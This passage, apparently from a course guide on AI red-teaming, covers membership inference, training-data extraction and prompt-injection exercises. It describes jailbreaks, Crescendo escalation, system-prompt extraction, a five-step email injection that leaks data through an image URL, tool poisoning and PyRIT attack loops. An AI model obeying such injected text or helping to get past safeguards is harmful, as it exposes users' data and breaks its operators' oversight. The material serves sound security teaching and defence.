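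In the simplest membership inference attack, learners calculate the model's loss on a record and guess that the record was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so records in it tend to have lower losses. But some records are so easy that any decent model gets them right, whether or not it was trained on them.

Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on an image classifier and got about 60 per cent of guesses right, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Of the one per cent of images with the lowest losses, which should have been the easiest to identify as members, only 48 per cent were members. All the images in the one per cent with the highest losses were non-members. The attack was therefore good at ruling records out, but it could not identify members with any confidence.

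### Comparison with reference models

A better attack tests whether the loss is low for that particular record. Shokri and colleagues took a step towards this in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) by training "shadow models" that imitated the target on similar data. They knew which records each shadow model had trained on, so they could label its outputs "in" or "out" and train another classifier to tell the two apart. Yeom and colleagues found in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) that a simple threshold on the loss came close to the shadow-model attack's accuracy.

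The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), by Carlini and colleagues, uses the extra models, also called reference models, to judge each record separately. Half of the models train on the record and half don't. The attacker collects the score that each model gives the record's correct class, then fits one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the record ("in") and another to the scores from those that didn't ("out"). The attacker then queries the target model with the record and calculates how much more likely its score is under the "in" curve than under the "out" curve.

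Suppose that models trained on an unusual record give it an average score of 4 and models trained without it give it an average of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model gives it 3.5, the likelihood ratio is e^((1.5² − 0.5²)/2), or about 2.7, which favours membership. An easy record might have averages of 6.1 and 6.0. If the target gives it 6, the ratio is very close to 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The loss threshold would instead rank the easy record as more likely to be a member, because its loss is lower (0.002 against 0.03).

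The next table compares the attacks on two image classifiers and a small language model. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The figures for members found are true-positive rates when the attacker wrongly labels only 0.1 per cent of non-members as members.

| Attack | Correct guesses: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language model | Members found: CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
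| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 78.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shadow models (Shokri) | 59.6% | 74.5% | — | 0.3% | 1.6% | — |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 82.6% | 65.6% | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

LiRA makes only a few more correct guesses on the images, but it identifies far more members when false positives must be rare. It also needs much more computing. These tests used 256 reference models, and a CIFAR model took six minutes to train, so training them one after another would take about 26 hours. An instructor could train them once and share them with the class, because the same set works for every record.

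### What the error rates mean for one accusation

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Whether learners should believe a particular positive result depends on the attack's precision, which varies with π, the share of candidates who really are members:

precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

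Take an attack with a true-positive rate of 2 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and give it 10,000 candidates.

| Members among the candidates | Members identified | Non-members accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 (1%) | 2 | 9.9 | 17% |

The attack is the same in both rows. Labs usually have equal numbers of members and non-members, so a learner might see 95 per cent precision in a lab and expect the same from a real system, where most candidates may never have been in the training data.

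Many membership-inference papers report the AUC, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate. This is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Carlini and colleagues object that the AUC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates, including those no attacker would accept. An attack that identifies one member in a thousand with certainty and learns nothing about the rest would have an AUC barely above 0.5, even though the members it identified would have lost their privacy.

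### Membership inference on large language models

Training hundreds of reference copies of a large language model is too expensive for most researchers, so for years they tested weaker membership inference attacks. These attacks did poorly, which could have meant either that they were too weak or that the models reveal little about whether a text was in their training data. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, each with up to a billion parameters, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*.

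LiRA did better than chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of data suited to their size. The highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model's was only 0.553. When the team trained a model with 140 million parameters for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. Companies often fine-tune a model on a small dataset over several passes, so these attacks may be more of a threat to fine-tuned models than to models trained in one pass.

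In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks that need less computation on OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters and published training data. The best attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, among the simplest tested, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. This roughly corrects for text that is easy to predict, without any reference models. Sets of curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other data. The attacks improved as the models grew from 1 to 13 billion parameters, but hardly improved beyond that.

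Some earlier papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8, but those results are disputed, mostly because of their test sets. Researchers who don't control a model's training have to guess which texts were in the training data. One popular test set, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. An attack can score well on such a set by detecting mentions of recent events, even if it gets no information from the model.

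Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, checked six test sets with a simple classifier that counted words, without using the language model, and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and warns that even carefully matched groups can differ in their unusual examples. Shi and colleagues matched their groups by date, quality and vocabulary where they could, and a word-counting classifier then had an AUC of 0.50, the chance level expected for matched groups. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42.

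Even with careful matching, these attacks may not be enough to support an accusation against a company. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that an author who suspects that a model was trained on an article can't know the attack's false-positive rate. To measure it, the author would need similar articles that were just as likely to be in the training data but weren't, and for a published article there may be no such set. This seems right for an outsider, but an instructor who split the data at random before training can measure the rate, and so can a company that tests its own model and has kept a random part of the data aside.

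*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two explanations for the attacks' poor results. One pass through a huge dataset may leave little trace of any single text. The boundary between members and non-members is also fuzzy, because a text that wasn't in the data may still share many phrases with texts that were. If a model trained on nine copies of a press release but not the tenth, it is hard to say whether the tenth should count as a member.

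### Memorised training text

Language models can also repeat parts of their training data. In the standard test, learners give the model 50 tokens of known training text and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover whole books from commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two models refused at first, so the team used an automated jailbreak that varied the request at random until one version worked. The percentages below show how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages.

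| Model | Attempts with the jailbreak | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

This was an unusually favourable case because the team chose mostly books that another model was known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. The table isn't a fair ranking because the team used different settings for each model. The models are old now, but the method still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the team had warned the companies.

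A book's popularity seems to explain much of the variation. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) used a model from the Llama 3 70B family to rebuild all of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* very closely from its first 500 tokens. They had less success with less popular books, which probably appear fewer times in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) also found large differences between books and between models, and that the largest Llama 3 models had memorised most of several books.

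These results show that a model can leak training data even when a learner finds that membership inference barely works. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between membership inference and extraction in their own models. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. Yet even the easiest of those to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Learners therefore need to test for membership and for memorised text separately.

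They should also allow for small differences when they score the output. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a Llama 2 model had essentially no chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. Public-domain books suit this lab because learners can check the text freely. If the target can search the web, learners should switch that off first, because the model may otherwise look up the book instead of reproducing it from memory.

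## Exercises on language-model applications and agents

In most of a current course's labs, learners try to change what a language model does rather than recover what it has learned. They type direct prompt injections and jailbreaks into a chat window, and plant indirect injections in content the application will read.

### Why a model obeys the wrong text

Penetration testers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that many web-security specialists expect prompt injection to work the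 same way. He thinks there may never be an equivalent fix, because language models don't separate commands from other text.

Applications label each message with a role, such as "system" for the company's hidden instructions, "user" for the person typing, or "tool" for the contents of a file or web page. But the labels go into the same sequence of tokens as everything else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and delimiters as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

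Developers therefore train models to give some roles priority over others. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, rank the roles as system, developer, user and tool. They define correct behaviour by narrowing down the possible answers. B₀ is the set of all answers, and Cᵢ is the set that the instructions of role i allow. Going from the highest role to the lowest,

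Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one answer, and otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If a developer forbids swearing, the model should still write a limerick about inflation when a user asks for one, because a clean limerick satisfies both instructions. If the user asks for swear words, no answer satisfies both, so the model should follow the developer and ignore the request. It should also ignore instructions to swear on a web page, since text from tools ranks below the user's instructions.

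Training makes a model more likely to follow this rule but doesn't guarantee it. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept writing new attacks, then hired 127 people to attack the trained model. Each combination of target and task type usually had a $510 bounty, shared among those who succeeded. The attackers could revise their attempts.

| Target | Average attempts per task | Success rate per task | Success rate per attempt |
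|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor that checks answers | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The same training raised the share of prompt injections the model resisted from 44 to 100 per cent on OpenAI's own fixed set, but the hired attackers still sometimes succeeded.

The ranking also works only if the model tracks which role each sentence came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer the role largely from how the text sounds. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to each token. In one test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model, they labelled a whole conversation as user text. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered, on average, at 85 per cent as reasoning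 and 2 per cent as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest. A command on a web page can therefore work even when the software has labelled the page correctly.

### Microsoft's twelve challenges

The Playground Labs from Microsoft consist of six easy challenges, four of medium difficulty and two hard ones.

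| Category | Labs | Difficulty | Task | Skill it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 1, 7 | Easy, medium | Get the contents of a password file | Working out why a model refuses |
| Revealing the hidden prompt | 2, 8 | Easy, medium | Get a secret word from the chatbot's instructions | Getting information out in a changed form |
| Multi-turn escalation | 3, 4, 5 | Easy | In lab 5, get profanity about inflation | Planning a whole conversation |
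| Indirect prompt injection | 6, 11, 12 | Easy, medium, hard | Inject instructions through a mock web page | Attacking through something the model reads |
| Multi-turn escalation with guardrails | 9, 10 | Medium, hard | Repeat one of the easy tasks against added defences | Identifying which defence blocked the attack |

In lab 1, learners use social engineering, which penetration testers already know from phishing. When the chatbot refuses, learners have to change one thing at a time to work out whether the obstacle was the subject, the lack of a good reason or a particular word. Lab 7 repeats the task but calls for several techniques. Learners should also repeat a successful attack in a new chat, because a chatbot can make up passwords, and an invented password, unlike a real one, will probably change between chats. A direct injection often harms the company that runs the chatbot. The matching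 video from Microsoft uses the case of a chatbot and a $1 SUV.

Labs 2 and 8 involve a secret word in the chatbot's hidden instructions, which Microsoft calls the metaprompt. Lab 2 introduces encoding and obfuscation, since a chatbot that refuses to print the word may still spell it out, translate it or put it into a simple code. Real system prompts sometimes contain more sensitive information. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), a capture-the-flag study, mentions documented cases of prompts containing database credentials and keys to paid services. Learners should recommend moving such secrets out of the prompt, because no wording of the instructions reliably protects them.

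The multi-turn labs teach Crescendo, a technique that starts with a harmless question and goes slightly beyond the chatbot's last answer with each new request. In the inflation lab, a learner might begin with rising prices and gradually steer the conversation towards angrier language. The chatbot's earlier answers stay in the context and make another in the same style more likely. If the chatbot refuses, going back a step usually helps more than arguing. Microsoft switches off the safety filters for these three labs, so the model's training is the only defence.

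Jailbreaks can succeed far more often when the attacker has several turns. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, which makes an automated red-teaming tool, measured a jailbreak success rate against GPT-5.2 of 4.3 per cent at baseline and 78.5 per cent over several turns. Some of that increase may reflect the extra chances an attacker gets in a longer conversation.

For indirect injection, learners have to anticipate what a user will ask about the mock web page, because the injected text competes with that request. They also have to consider who could realistically edit such a page. A company's home page would be hard to change, but anyone can post a product review.

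Labs 9 and 10 add guardrails. In Microsoft's *Challenge 07*, a separate exercise, learners work from the developer's side, configuring checks on input and output and choosing whether a detection blocks a message or only annotates it. An attacker sees only that the attempt failed and has to infer the cause from the response. Refusals that vary in wording probably came from the model, while an identical error message every time probably came from a filter. The distinction matters because gradual escalation may get past a filter that checks each incoming message separately, but the final answer still has to pass the output filter.

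Both guardrail labs have a harmful objective. An instructor could use the inflation task instead, but would then need a filter that catches swearing.

### One planted document in an office assistant

The next step up from a mock web page is an assistant that can act. Suppose a lab provides a mock office assistant that searches a company's email and shared files and displays its answers in a browser. The learner plays an outsider who can only send email, and has to get an invented contract price onto a web server that belongs to the lab. The attack has five steps:

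1. The learner emails a supplier guide with an instruction to the assistant among the ordinary text, and the software adds the guide to its search index.
2. An employee asks about suppliers, and the search retrieves the guide.
3. The model treats the instruction as if the employee had given it.
4. The assistant searches the contracts for the price, using the employee's permissions.
5. The answer includes an image whose web address contains the price. The browser requests the image automatically, and the price appears in the server's log.

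The employee did nothing unusual and clicked on nothing. At least one control was available at every step.

| Step | Control | Kind of protection |
|---|---|---|
| The guide enters the index | Keep outsiders' files out until someone approves them | Reliable if the reviewer notices the instruction |
| The search retrieves it | Search outsiders' files only when the employee asks for them | Reliable for all other questions |
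| The model obeys it | Mark untrusted text, scan it for injections, train the model to ignore them | Lowers the odds |
| The assistant searches the contracts | Block access to private files after it has read an outsider's text | Reliable |
| The price leaves | Load images only from approved addresses | Reliable if the list is sound |

Microsoft (2025) calls a defence probabilistic if it only lowers the odds that an attack succeeds, and deterministic if it rules out a particular attack. Its best-known probabilistic defence, Spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. The software puts a random delimiter around the text, inserts a special character throughout it, or encodes all of it, and instructs the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. Microsoft also sells a classifier, Prompt Shields, that scans for prompt injections.

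Probabilistic defences work much better against a fixed set of attacks than against an attacker who adapts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested Spotlighting and a simpler method that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1 per cent with a benchmark's standard attacks, but above 95 per cent for both defences once an automated search tailored the attacks to them. Human attackers also broke both. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tried having a second model rewrite each tool's output without the injected instructions. This worked well until the attacker knew about the defence and had ten rounds to revise each attack. Labs should therefore let learners attack a defence more than once before anyone records that it worked.

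For the fourth step, David C passes on the rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An outsider can't search the contracts, so an assistant that has just read an outsider's email shouldn't be able to either. But the assistant then can't compare a supplier's offer with the current contract, which the employee may want it to do.

Microsoft also relies on user consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Consent would not have helped in the office example, because the browser fetched the image automatically.

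This chain closely resembles EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), the attacker's email got past Microsoft's injection classifier, and the next defence failed to remove links written in a certain format. The data then left through a Microsoft address that the browser's rules already allowed. Those rules were deterministic, but such rules block only what their author thought to exclude. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft has fixed the flaw and knows of no attack on a customer.

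*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that also started with an email and made the assistant search the victim's inbox, but required the victim to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, less than a year before researchers demonstrated the version that needs no click. Testers who find one way to extract data should therefore look for others.

Learners should also check where an attack would leave evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. The request that carried the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found nothing in its own logs. A lab could let learners read the defender's logs after an attack to see which steps left a trace.

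An injection can also do harm without leaking data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and an injection in a marketing message makes it mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The competition's scoring would suit a course. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a judging model checked whether its final answer hid this from the user. Participants got credit only if the attack passed both checks.

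### What the 2026 courses add

The newer courses apply the same idea to more parts of the system. AI Red Team Academy, a free course with eight labs that run in Docker, has learners build a RAG application and then attack it. A planted document has no effect until the search retrieves it, so learners have to write one that is close in meaning to the questions they expect. The document can just state a false refund policy, which the model may then repeat to every customer who asks. A scanner that looks for instructions would miss this document because it contains none.

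MCP servers, which connect models to tools, give attackers another way to reach the model. Each server describes its tools in ordinary language, and these descriptions become part of the model's context. SANS teaches tool poisoning, in which the attacker hides instructions in a description, and the rug pull, in which a server offers harmless tools until the user approves it and then changes them. Software can prevent a rug pull by saving the approved description and asking for approval again if it changes, but preventing tool poisoning requires someone to read the descriptions before approving them.

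OffSec has a module on systems whose agents pass work to one another. Learners alter messages, impersonate agents and disrupt the order of work. Suppose a refund agent accepts any message labelled as coming from its supervisor. Cryptographic signatures would stop a forger, but they wouldn't help if the real supervisor agent had read an injected instruction and passed it on, because the supervisor's signature would be valid. The refund agent would need its own limit, such as a maximum payment that the model can't change.

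In the supply-chain labs, learners tamper with files that a company downloads. Opening a file in pickle, a common Python format, can run code, so a tampered model can take over a computer as soon as someone loads it. Learners at AI Red Team Academy also practise typosquatting, or publishing a malicious model under a name very close to a trusted one. The SANS labs on exposed servers and dashboards require less ingenuity.

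Much of this is ordinary security work, as the next table shows.

| What learners attack | Ordinary flaw | Usual repair | What is specific to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | A database without a password, or SQL injection in the RAG software | Authentication and parameterised queries | A document that the model obeys or believes |
| Tool server | No check on who is calling or what they may do | Authentication and narrow permissions | Instructions in a tool's description |
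| Messages between agents | A forged sender | Signatures | A genuine agent that passes on an injection |
| Model file | Code that runs on opening, or a look-alike name | Safer file formats and checks on the source | A backdoor in the parameters |
| Model server | Open to the internet | A password and a firewall | Very little |

An experienced penetration tester could find most of the flaws in the second column without knowing how a language model works, and the owner can repair them permanently. The problems in the last column have no equally dependable repair. A 2025 article on the blog of NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* applies a similar division to CVEs, the entries in the public register of software flaws. According to its title, they belong in "Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models". EchoLeak fits this view, since its CVE entry is for the Copilot product and the fix was a change to the service.

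### Whether jailbreak practice teaches a lasting skill

Sceptics argue that learners who practise jailbreaks memorise tricks that stop working with the next model. *JailMeter* (2026) supports this. It reran 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families, and success generally fell on the newer models. Some small models also resisted well, but only because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) notes that new attacks appear so quickly that published figures for a model's robustness soon go out of date. A list of techniques from last year's course may therefore include attacks that work less well on current models and omit newer ones.

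The success rates that learners see in these exercises may be unreliable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translated the request into a language with little training data. A scorer that looked for keywords counted 96.0 per cent as successful, but a model that judged the content of the answers counted only 2.7 per cent. The team also sent each request 100 times unchanged, and half of the requests succeeded by the stricter measure. A learner who tries a dozen techniques and succeeds with the last may therefore have learned nothing about that technique, because repeating the original request might have worked just as well.

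Current defences have also made quick successes rarer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed for a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of requests, rose from minutes to several hours. The improvement is uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, the speaker says some kinds of request still take about ten minutes, and the latest models from different companies take from 30 minutes to five hours.

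The results for prompt injection vary just as much. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic published these figures about its own model, and outsiders have little to compare them with. A VentureBeat comparison from before Opus 5 found that OpenAI had published a single injection score, for one kind of use, and Google had published none. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fails when the attack arrives in the chat, but fails more often when it arrives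 through tools and outside content (indirect injection). A course that had to choose between the two would do better to teach indirect injection.

Defenders of jailbreak practice reply that the weaknesses behind individual prompts outlast the prompts themselves. The best evidence is the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers then tried a sample of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

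An earlier competition had a similar result. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and the best attacks also worked on two models outside the competition. But attacks that work across models of the same period may still fail on the next generation. Dziemian and colleagues tested one newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and the sampled attacks succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for Opus 4.5 also rest on only 44 attacks, and participants could adapt what worked on one model for use on another.

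The competition also offers some evidence that skill matters. A small number of participants had a disproportionate effect on the results, and four of the five most widely successful families of attack each came from a single person. Persistence doesn't fully explain success. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a different test, attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt and 63 per cent with 100. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. Some targets are evidently much harder to attack than others, and finding a different approach works better against them than repeated attempts. This evidence doesn't show that a course can teach people to find such approaches.

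Both sides are probably right about different parts of the exercise. The wording of a successful jailbreak will probably stop working, and the technique may too. Learners are more likely to keep the habits of working out which layer blocked them, changing one thing at a time and repeating a result before they believe it. Knowledge of what an assistant can read and which tools it can call should last even longer, because it concerns the software around the model. An instructor could test this by saving a newly released model for the end of the course and asking learners to attack it without their notes.

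The transfer results also suggest that learners who practise only on an old or weak model may pick up attacks that fail on stronger ones. But a strong model may take too long to break. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot, while the full labs in the SANS course can average at most 72 minutes. Instructors could start learners on a weak model, then give them a current one with a harmless objective and award points for attacks that work on both.

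## Automated tools and AI agents in the exercises

Microsoft's free video series teaches learners to automate attacks by building a program with PyRIT. Such a program can make thousands of attempts in one lab, while a learner typing every message by hand may manage a few dozen.

### The attack loop in PyRIT

An automated attack loop needs an objective, something to generate attempts, a target, a scorer and a stopping rule. In what Microsoft calls its simplest multi-turn attack, one language model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a scorer judges the answer. If the attempt fails, the first model writes another prompt. According to Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.RedTeamingAttack*, the loop allows ten turns by default.

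Suppose a lab has a cooking assistant with instructions to discuss only food. Learners could write the loop like this:

```
objective = "the cooking assistant writes a poem about trains"
history   = empty

repeat up to 10 times:
    prompt = generator(objective, history)
    answer = target(converter(prompt))
    passed = scorer(objective, answer)
    add prompt, answer and passed to history
    if passed: save history and exit

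save history and report that no attempt succeeded
```

The converter is an optional step that changes the prompt's form, for example by translating it or turning it into a Word document. Learners can chain several converters and replace any other part of the loop without rewriting the rest. The target can be something other than a chatbot. For indirect prompt injection, Microsoft suggests a storage account as the first target, where the loop leaves a document for a second target to read. Learners who have planted a document by hand can use this setup to automate the same attack.

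A person can still edit the prompt before it goes to the target and decide the final score, as Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT* points out. An instructor could have learners do both jobs at first, then hand the jobs to the software one at a time. According to Microsoft's *PyRIT*, the tool's current release also has a command-line scanner and a browser interface, so penetration testers who can't program can use it too.

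NVIDIA's garak works more like a conventional vulnerability scanner. It runs dozens of categories of ready-made tests, called probes, and uses detectors to check the model's answers. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe its emphasis as breadth of coverage, which makes it useful for a first look at an unfamiliar model. PyRIT is better suited to pursuing one objective across a conversation. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is for classifiers and other traditional models. It changes pixels or other features rather than words, and learners can use it to run attacks such as FGSM and PGD without writing the gradient code.

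### Why repetition matters

Bullwinkel and colleagues value automation partly because testing at scale lets a red team estimate how likely a failure is. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt at an attack has a 5 per cent chance of success, at least one attempt will succeed 40 per cent of the time in a run of ten, and 92 per cent of the time in a run of 50. A learner who gives up after ten failures will therefore often miss a weakness that a program that keeps trying would find. Even 50 failures don't rule out the weakness, since all 50 attempts would still fail about 8 per cent of the time.

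Real attempts are not independent, though, so the formula can be badly wrong. In the prompt-injection results that Schneier on Security reports for GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts 38 per cent for 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 20.0 per cent. As with Claude Opus 4.5, some targets are probably much harder than others. In an extreme case, attempts might succeed half the time on one target in ten and never on the rest. The average success rate would still be 5 per cent, but 50 attempts on each target would break only 10 per cent of the targets, not the 92 per cent that the formula predicts.

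The loop also makes each attempt depend on earlier ones. The generator can use each answer to improve later prompts, but a conversation full of refusals may make the target more likely to refuse again. A learner finds out little more by sending the same prompt 50 times to a model with its randomness turned down than by sending it once. Learners can get more out of repetition by varying the approach and starting some attempts in a fresh conversation.

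### How scorer errors build up

The same formula applies to the scorer's mistakes. Suppose a target never fails, but the scorer wrongly marks 1 per cent of its answers as successful attacks. If the errors are independent, about 40 per cent of 50-attempt runs will end in a false success. Because the loop stops at the first reported success, the error also ends the search for a real weakness.

Some scorers are much worse than that. In Microsoft's tests, the GPT-4o judge that looked only for refusals counted 58 of the 204 failed answers as successes. At that rate, ten turns against a perfectly secure target would have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one false success. The stricter judge passed 17, which gives a 58 per cent chance over ten turns. These figures are rough, because a judge that makes a mistake on one answer will probably repeat it on similar ones, and a target that always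 gives the same plain refusal would be easier to judge.

False passes matter most when real successes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed and the scorer wrongly passes 1 per cent of the rest, about half of the reported successes are false. Learners should therefore read the conversation behind each reported success and rerun the attack. They should also read some of the failures, because a scorer that misses a real success keeps the loop running and may steer the generator away from an approach that worked.

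An attack success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. It may be the share of prompts that succeed, of whole conversations that succeed, or of objectives achieved at least once, and the last is usually much higher than the first. A learner's report should give the number of tries allowed and the scorer along with the percentage.

### Automated and manual attacks on Crucible

Dreadnode's practice platform, Crucible, provides the largest dataset on how people approach such exercises. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 language-model challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Players could type into a chat window or send requests from their own code, and Dreadnode supplied code examples.

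Only 1.97 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.79 per cent of the challenges they tried. The success rate per attempt is heavily influenced by a few extremes, such as one user who made 37,698 attempts and one very hard challenge that attracted 55,201. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41.1 per cent of users never solved anything.

To compare automated with manual work, Dreadnode then divided the records into sessions and labelled the obvious ones by rule. A session counted as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. A trained classifier and two language models helped sort the rest. The next table counts each pair of user and challenge once.

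| How the user worked on the challenge | Combinations | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | About 6,300 | 47.6% |
| With any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Automated sessions only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Both kinds of session | 187 | 63.1% |

(The paper describes automation as the choice of 5.2 per cent of users in one place and 5.2 per cent of attacks in another. The figure actually fits the share of these combinations.)

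The gap of about 22 percentage points between automated and manual sessions doesn't measure how much automation would help a typical learner. Users chose their own methods, and those who wrote code were probably more skilled and more determined. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0, so the comparison is partly between people who kept going and people who soon stopped, and a session abandoned after three messages counts as a manual failure. Difficulty also affected the choice of method, since few people would write a program for a challenge they could quickly solve by hand.

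Comparing users on the same challenge controls for difficulty but not for skill. On one challenge, puppeteer3, about 34 of the 336 users automated some of their work, and 72 per cent of them succeeded, against 52 per cent of the rest. On many of the other challenges, only a handful of users used automation.

Dreadnode recommends a hybrid method, in which people find a promising idea and software explores variations of it. In these data, however, users who combined manual and automated work did worse than those who only automated. Many of them may have turned to code after failing by hand, which would mean that they were working on harder problems, but the records are not enough to tell whether they did.

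Two examples from the study show what each method is good at. An automated session against a chatbot with a database failed 613 times, then succeeded with a request that misspelt the name of the forbidden table. Few people would have continued that long. On another challenge, a person got the secret in only 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle.

### Language models as players

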